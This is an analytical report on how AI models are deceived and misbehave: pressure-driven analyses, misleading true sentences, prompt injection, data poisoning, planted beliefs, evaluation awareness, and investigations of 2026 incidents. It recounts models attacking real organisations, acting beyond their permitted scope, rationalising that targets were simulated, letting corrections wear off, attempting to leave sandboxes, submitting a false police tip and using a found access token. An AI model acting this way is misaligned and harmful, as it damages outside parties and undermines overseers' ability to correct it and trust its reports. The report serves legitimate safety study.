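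Allen and Peterson invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. After the mergers, prices rose by 7 to 10% in three of the six departments and did not change in the rest, so the true average rise was about 4.2% by the end. Fourteen models, all able to run statistical code, received the same data with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after merging. In one of the others, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the other, that they do not.

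The models with the most accurate estimates under the neutral request often changed them the most when the user wanted to find no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. The pattern was similar when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

However, their measure of stability probably exaggerates the trade-off. For each department, they divide the drop in the estimate by the neutral estimate, then average the results over the six departments. In three of them the true effect is zero, so an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero. A model that drops from 0.2% to zero in one of these departments gets the same score as one that drops from 8% to zero in a department where prices really rose. The raw estimates and a separate score for the quality of the analysis also got worse under pressure, so the effect is real. Its link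 with capability is less certain because it rests on only 14 models.

The experiment also does not show that pressure changed what a model believed. "Use the attached dataset to show this effect" is an instruction, and a model might follow it while knowing the conclusion is wrong, as models did in Ren and colleagues' tests of lying. Either way, the reader gets a wrong analysis. As an easy check, Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question with opposite wordings and distrusting any conclusion that changes.

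### True sentences that mislead

A skilled deceiver may not need to say anything false. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a single sentence to a model's evidence without changing the rest. The sentence was supposed to be true given that evidence, and it cast doubt on one step between the evidence and the right conclusion. In one case, a model had correctly judged a piece of code to be unsafe because an outsider could insert content into a web page. The researchers added a correct note that a different operation in the code stayed within its memory limits. The model then judged the code safe with 98% confidence, although the original flaw was still there.

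The tests covered 18 models, with 1,000 questions about medical research and 1,000 about whether a piece of code had a security flaw. An attacking model, which had the right answers, wrote up to ten sentences per question and tried them on the target model one at a time. On average, these sentences overturned 55% of the correct answers from OpenAI's models and 80% of those from open models. The table shows the OpenAI results.

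| Model | Medicine: right at first | Medicine: overturned | Code: right at first | Code: overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 64% | 57% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | 57% | 54% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 52% | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68% | 66% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 74% | 60% | 71% | 58% |
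| GPT-5.6 terra | 78% | 48% | 69% | 43% |

Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Within the GPT-5.4 family, they resisted misleading better than smaller models on code and about equally well on medicine, but the largest GPT-4.1 model was by far the easiest to mislead about code. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their counterparts on medicine in all five comparisons, while results on code were mixed.

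The open models averaged 54% on the code samples, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the samples contained a flaw. If a model with that score knows some answers and guesses the others, about 84% of its right answers are lucky guesses. The attack overturned 93% of the open models' right answers, but this reveals little about how well they hold on to something they know. By the same calculation, about 45% of GPT-5.6 terra's right answers on code would be lucky guesses, close to the 43% that the attack overturned. Yet the model's average stated confidence in its new, wrong answers was 86%, so a user would have had no warning.

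Allowing ten attempts per question also favors the attacker. When the attacking model had to pick one sentence without testing any on the target, it overturned 27% of GPT-5.6 terra's right answers on medicine and 21% on code. These rates are more realistic for someone who gets a single chance. The sentence's content also mattered. In a smaller comparison with three attempts, the share of answers overturned was 26.5 percentage points higher with targeted sentences than with neutral restatements of the same evidence.

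Checking the added sentence for truth caught few of the attacks. GPT-5.6 luna, acting as a judge, found an invented fact in only 12% of the sentences that had misled models on medical questions and 4% of those that had misled them on code. Discussion between models made wrong answers more common. Hu and colleagues assembled teams of three models. Before discussion, the majority was right in half of the teams and wrong in the other half. After debating, 24% of the teams that had been right were wrong, and only 5% of those that had been wrong were right. All three members saw the misleading sentence, so their agreement added no new evidence.

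### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent that reads web pages, emails or files may find text that a stranger planted to direct it, such as a line in a document instructing it to forward its user's private data. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent has to treat such text as information about the document and never as an order, which is difficult because the user's instructions and the document reach the model as one stream of text.

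Developers now publish success rates for these attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of especially strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. With ten attempts the attacker succeeded in about a third of cases, and with a hundred in 63%. The single-attempt rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can send a hundred emails. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so attacks seem to fail in some situations however often the attacker tries.

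Many defences scan incoming text for signs of an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that rewords its hidden instruction, without changing its meaning, until it gets past whatever defence is in place. If a developer retrains the scanner on those attacks, the attacker repeats the process against the new scanner.

The defences that held up best against *AutoDojo* restrict where each detail of an action may come from, rather than looking for malicious text. For instance, an agent paying a bill might accept an account number only from the user's own list of suppliers, so a number in an email could not reach the payment form however persuasive the email was. Such a rule works equally well however easily the model is deceived, but it also blocks some legitimate requests, such as paying a supplier who has just changed banks.

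### Corrupted training data

A deceiver can also act before the model exists, by placing documents where a developer will collect them as training text. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of this attack depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and included documents in which a certain phrase came before gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish when given the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

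Producing gibberish on cue is a harmless fault, which the researchers chose because it is easy to measure. The experiment doesn't show whether a similar number of documents would plant something more useful to an attacker in a much larger model, or whether later training would remove it. But it points to a gap in the argument that capable systems will discover the truth. Getting better at noticing contradictions doesn't help a model detect the planted habit, because nothing else in the world depends on what follows a made-up phrase, so there is nothing for the habit to contradict.

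### Planted beliefs

False facts about the world are different because they can clash with other things a model has learned. Slocum and colleagues, whose cake and gravity experiments were described earlier, sorted 24 false facts by how badly they clash. They trained a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on one fact at a time, using 40,000 invented documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

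| Kind of falsehood | Example | Conflict with what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but no general knowledge |
| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts other knowledge on inspection |
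| Glaring falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers tested how deep a belief went by looking for its effects on answers to questions that did not mention it. For instance, they asked the model that believed in hotter ovens about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had it estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The planted beliefs affected these answers, sometimes even on distantly related topics. Belief in a false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

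The researchers then tried to talk the models out of their planted beliefs. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles weakened its belief only slightly. In a four-turn debate, a second model pointed out contradictions that followed from the false fact. The trained models mostly kept their belief, and often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented documents. Having a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reason for longer also did little to weaken its planted beliefs. When the researchers asked models to find the error in a text that stated a planted fact, most failed unless the fact was among the least plausible.

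Beliefs that came from the prompt were much shallower. For each falsehood, Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 highly persuasive sets of instructions asserting it, and used the most effective set. Models given these instructions acted on the false fact in practical tasks, but they often abandoned it when challenged, and their internal activity differed from the pattern for facts they had really learned. A deceiver who can only prompt a model therefore has less influence over its beliefs than one who can train it, though prompting may be enough to cause a single harmful action.

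These results partly support the flat-Earth argument. Glaring falsehoods were brittle, and the internal activity associated with them differed detectably from that of real knowledge, as one would expect if a belief with many false consequences is hard to maintain. The subtle technical claims are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The model had chemical knowledge that counted against methane-absorbing concrete, yet claims of this kind generally survived even when the researchers urged it to look for an error. The gravity model also had the correct law available but didn't always apply it, rejecting the false law in one setting and using it in another.

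Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Llama 3.3 is weak by today's standards and that their claim is about much more capable systems. This is a fair objection because the main experiments did not compare models of different strength. The best test would be to plant the same subtle falsehoods in a series of increasingly capable models and see whether the more capable ones lose them sooner without prompting. If they did, that would be strong evidence for the flat-Earth argument. If only glaring falsehoods failed to take hold, however capable the model, the argument would apply to obvious facts such as the shape of the Earth but to little that a deceiver would want to lie about.

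### Noticing that a situation is staged

Models have been much better at noticing one common kind of deception, a test made to look like real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on conversations.

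Models also suggest, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, far more often than earlier models. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on recognising that it is a test. These figures are more than a year old and count only suspicions that the model wrote down or revealed when asked, so a current model may well recognise more tests than they suggest.

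Evaluation awareness is the best experimental support for the view that capable systems are hard to fool, because test designers usually try to make their tests look real. But these tests are relatively easy to detect. They often reuse formats that appear in the training data, and they contain traces such as tidy file names or conveniently placed evidence. Designers also rarely try thousands of variations against the target and keep whatever works, as the Go attackers did. And a model can conclude that something is staged without knowing which part is false or what it should do differently.

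### Where capability helps

Capability helps most when a lie conflicts with many things the system already knows or can look up, and the liar gets few attempts. Flat-Earth claims and clumsy tests fit this description, and they should fool models less often as models improve. Single attempts at prompt injection may also fit, given their low success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, but developers train specifically against those attacks, so general capability doesn't fully explain that rate.

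The evidence gives little reason to expect greater capability to protect a system from an attacker who can practise on a copy of it. KataGo was far stronger than any person, yet it lost to a player worse than an amateur because the attacker only had to find one weakness. Attackers also improve as their targets become more capable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 luna wrote the misleading sentences, which overturned more than half of its own correct answers.

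A model that checks claims against the facts can still be misled by selective evidence or pressure from an employer, neither of which requires a falsehood. It can also be misled by a falsehood that has few consequences it can check. Claims about who is asking and why are often of this kind, and in 2025 attackers deceived Claude by posing as security testers. A model can give such claims little weight, but it will then refuse some honest people who cannot prove what they say.

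## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

In the 2026 hacking exercises, the Claude models' own developer told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The testing firm Irregular had built the exercises, which were a common type called capture the flag, in which a model has to find secret text hidden on another machine. In seven runs, four Claude models attacked systems belonging to real organisations, and one published malicious software that real machines installed.

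### Two explanations

Anthropic's July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to a false belief and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models do not act as their developers intend. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. None of the models pursued a goal of its own. The newest of the three models that Anthropic then knew about stopped when it recognised a real target, which the company took as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better.

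Some details in the July account were already hard to explain as honest mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would not be acceptable, but it then dismissed the concern. One of its reasons was that the computers showed the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

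In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which it had reached quickly from the models' chains of thought because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. After a longer investigation, it named two faults instead: biased reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

If the models were honestly mistaken, an accurate description of their situation should have been enough to prevent the attacks. But if they were interpreting the evidence to suit the task, better evidence might have changed little. Anthropic could test these explanations by replaying the recorded runs from chosen points with different evidence in them.

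### Three models and the same false claim

After failing for a long time to get what it needed from its intended target, a fictional company, Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It usually recognised that this company was real but wrongly believed it had authorisation. Anthropic tested this by pausing the recorded run at various points and inserting questions. The model said yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and never said no. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. It thought the organisers most likely had an arrangement with the company, but on average it gave a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

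That is a large risk to take with somebody else's computers, and the model rarely considered it. In replays of key moments, its chain of thought questioned who owned the system or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time. Yet when Anthropic asked who exactly had given permission, the model admitted every time that it had none. Its behaviour also changed in response to evidence about permission, but not to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

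The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did consider whether the internet was real. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the question, ran tests, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% during the original run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the error was mostly a repeatable bias rather than bad luck.

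This same model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is the case. Replacing the real company's name with an invented one reduced the stopping rate to zero, so the evidence did affect the model's decisions, but not nearly enough.

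Allowing the model to give up would have helped more. The research model's intended target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of discovering the shutdown. An early version of Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, had tried to quit after accidentally breaking its intended target. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident in the same depth.

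### The experiments on Mythos 5

Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about its 30th action. It took about 1,850 more actions without ever systematically testing whether the internet was real. Anthropic showed the output of each action, without context, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its chain of thought only three times, after about 1% of actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored whether it was real.

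This comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the 1% includes only remarks the model made unprompted. The fresh copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to doubt at first that the internet was real. But as the earlier calculation showed, an initial belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, and here the model became more certain.

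Anthropic traced that change by pausing the run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish its software, around action 70, about 88% of its answers were yes. By action 250, the figure was about 15%. It fell to near zero after the first compaction, an automatic step that replaces the earlier text of a long run with a summary, and was still near zero when the model published the software. After a second compaction, it jumped to about 40% and settled around 30%. A compaction changes nothing in the outside world, so the jump probably came from the new summary.

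The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Describing the question as a private note that no operator would read raised the rate of admissions from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, and the method can't show which, if any, is honest.

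Replaying the run with edited evidence avoids this problem, because it measures what the model does. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point in the run, the rate of such actions was higher but also did not depend on the evidence.

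Mythos 5 gave up its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine it had reached was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that statement, it gave up the plan every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seemed to need near certainty of causing real harm before it would stop, whereas a cautious agent would stop at a modest chance.

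These replays began partway through a run, after the model had left the exercise, so its earlier conduct may explain some of its persistence. They covered two points in a single run and lasted only a few turns. Anthropic also warns that its insertions and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Differences between edited and unedited replays are more reliable than any single rate, because the artificial set-up affects both.

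Anthropic suspected that the model continued mainly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful step.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

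The reminder was an instruction and gave no information about whether the internet was real, so this experiment measures obedience, not belief. It still matters for oversight because three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half the effect of a clear correction. Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. Correcting an agent once and then leaving may therefore achieve less than it seems to.

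Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. The tools also showed signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and a phrase like "building a justification" may just describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

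It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. The model's behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because on five occasions it remarked that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, and taking such a step is not evidence of which it believed. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But these are also the two methods that depend on the model understanding its own reasons and reporting them honestly, and Anthropic's mistake in July was to rely on one of them.

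### The same model in another laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain the incident. AISI was also more careful than Anthropic in its initial claims. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its August statement that it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

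Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the most serious of these runs, in which the model targeted a volunteer software maintainer. They took the summary Mythos 5 had been working from and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the volunteer was real and had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses, or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, after about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

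This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line always stopped the original plan. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the most recent output, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns. If so, this would be another case of a correction wearing off.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it favours neither conclusion. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the person was simulated, whereas random errors would have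 pointed in both directions.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they would answer that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all of them Claude.

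OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was not in that comparison because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested it separately in simulated exercises in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke attacks on outside targets, the model carried them out in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced this to four of 49. None of Anthropic's instructions in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope, so a similar sentence might have prevented some of the harm.

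GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of those runs. Nobody was there to answer, and it received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic.

### What the checks caught and missed

Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs started two days later and found three incidents within a day. The company managed to reach two of the three organisations the models had attacked, and neither had noticed anything. However, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its software had automatically removed it within an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew it was there.

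The first review missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, which had not yet begun. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about one.

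The wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. That is reassuring only if Claude, which did the final review, can recognise such cases. There is some reason to doubt that it can, because the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also relied on a Claude model.

Other safeguards did better on the recorded runs. Like the new blocking monitors, the filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Those filters react to hacking in general, and the instructions for the exercise triggered them before the model had done anything. They would have stopped the test itself, so Anthropic switches them off for this work. A third safeguard, which checks each action that a coding agent proposes, would have stopped two of the incidents. But it would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions,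 perhaps because it was instructed to allow normal hacking exercises and this run looked like one.

The audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, but they had detected a small difference between two versions of Mythos 5 that turned out to matter. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, rewarding it only for accepting failure, and had left these tasks out of the other's training. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, but now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

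### Where the bias came from, and whether it is fading

Anthropic did not find a single cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its environment is real has some reason to guess that it is simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 took a reckless or dishonest action and justified it by saying that a website or program was not real. It was right each time, so it had no practice at recognising a real one. But this behaviour became less common during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

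To see how other models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It also gave them other coding tasks that required testing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the sealed environment they worked in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
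|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so these figures are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that the models steadily improved. Attempts to leave the sandbox and biased reasoning did both fall across the newer models. On the ten-point scale for biased reasoning, most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Mythos 5 was slightly less biased than Opus 4.6 on that test but took severely harmful actions almost four times as often in the hacking exercise, so biased reasoning alone probably doesn't explain its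 conduct.

The absolute rates are hard to interpret. They are higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run the model had also concluded, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. A low rate is ambiguous too. In AISI's replays of its own incident, the newer Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same thing while acting on real people.

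### Did a smart AI spot the lie?

The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smart AI to find was there, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 could recognize it. If the model in the incident had registered that the internet was real, the case supports their view that capable systems are hard to fool, and also their warning that knowing the truth doesn't make a system safe. If it sincerely believed in the simulation, one of the most capable models of its time kept believing a careless false statement for some 1,850 actions, though nobody was working to maintain the deception. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Mythos 5 is far from a superintelligence, but a false belief can do damage even if it lasts for only one long run.

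The case also gives little reason to think that capability alone determines how a system handles such evidence. Mythos 5 and the research model were about equally capable, but only the research model seriously investigated whether the internet was real. When questioned later about its bias, the research model admitted it at least partly every time, while Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers at the key moment in its own run. Differences in training seem more likely to explain this than differences in intelligence.

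Anthropic can establish only so much about its own models, because it trained them, wrote their instructions, chose which moments to replay and used language models to grade most of the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it, but withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected, so outsiders can't check its reading of those runs. Seven runs also provide almost no evidence about how often a model in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. Some of the conclusions, such as the improvement in newer models, suit the company, but others plainly do not. AISI's results, from a different team and a different incident, support the central finding on biased reasoning, although the two organisations discussed their work during the process.

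METR's investigation could address some of these gaps. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its own transcripts. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter review based only on a document Anthropic wrote. With fuller access, METR can check whether the searches missed anything and whether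 the published replays are representative. It will be harder to establish what Mythos 5 believed, since Anthropic's own researchers, who already had that access, sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

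## Incidents in use, and who noticed them

Few AI errors get an investigation as long as the one into the hacking exercises. Most that become public lead only to a news story or a short company statement, but these usually make clear what went wrong, who noticed and roughly when. The cases below date from 2025 and 2026. Some involve products people were using for work, and others involve agents that a company was testing on the live internet, where their mistakes could affect real people.

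### A ship that US forces nearly boarded

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the error for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Officials found the mistake when they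 went back to the underlying material, but by then military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

Neither the analyst nor whoever passed the report on caught the error, and it was discovered only when the next step was to board a ship from another nuclear power. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear whether the chatbot misread good intelligence or drew a plausible conclusion from poor intelligence. CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces, so a closer look depends on someone deciding to check.

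### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in a real, unsolved murder case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report that quotes the company's account at length, Anthropic had told the model, as a test, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a police form for tips about the killing. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting a form.

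The department's email system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days later, and shut down the test that day. Anthropic says it told the police on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police say it told them on October 7. Anthropic published the case on October 9. The police called the delay unacceptable.

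Anthropic described the impact of this and several other cases as minimal. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) objects that a spam filter in Philadelphia, not anything Anthropic had built, limited the damage. The filter did stop the message, although a detective might not have pursued a vague tip with no name or contact details either. But a spam filter doesn't check whether a witness exists, so it might have let through a fuller and more convincing lie or blocked an honest anonymous tip.

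Anthropic thinks Haiku was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it treated something real as part of an exercise, which resembles the mistake Anthropic first blamed for the simulation incidents.

### Cases that surfaced months later

The false tip was easy to recognise once someone looked. According to Novaknown, Anthropic had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk tests such as this one until last. The ten-week delay therefore came from the order of the review.

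The same review found other unwanted form submissions. In one test, Claude had to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also repeats a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents sent the US State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, which may be why the department processed none of them.

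Some of the cases in Anthropic's October report involve no obvious mistake. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction when it should stop. A model can do that while fully understanding its situation, so better knowledge would not necessarily prevent it.

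In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI has also described agents that took routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had approved.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, so for three months it could not check for itself what the agent had reached or close the gap the agent had used.

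### Wrong answers about voting

Everyday errors rarely come to light through an incident. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, testers asked several chatbots practical questions about voting, and the broadcaster NPR reported that some of the answers were wrong. The testers could spot these errors because they knew the right answers. A voter who asks about a deadline usually doesn't, and may discover the mistake only after the deadline has passed, or blame something else. If the rules have changed since a model's training, general ability helps little unless the model looks up the current ones, because a county's new deadline can't be inferred from the model's training data.

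### Attackers who posed as security testers

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and that November it described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state had directed the agent at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

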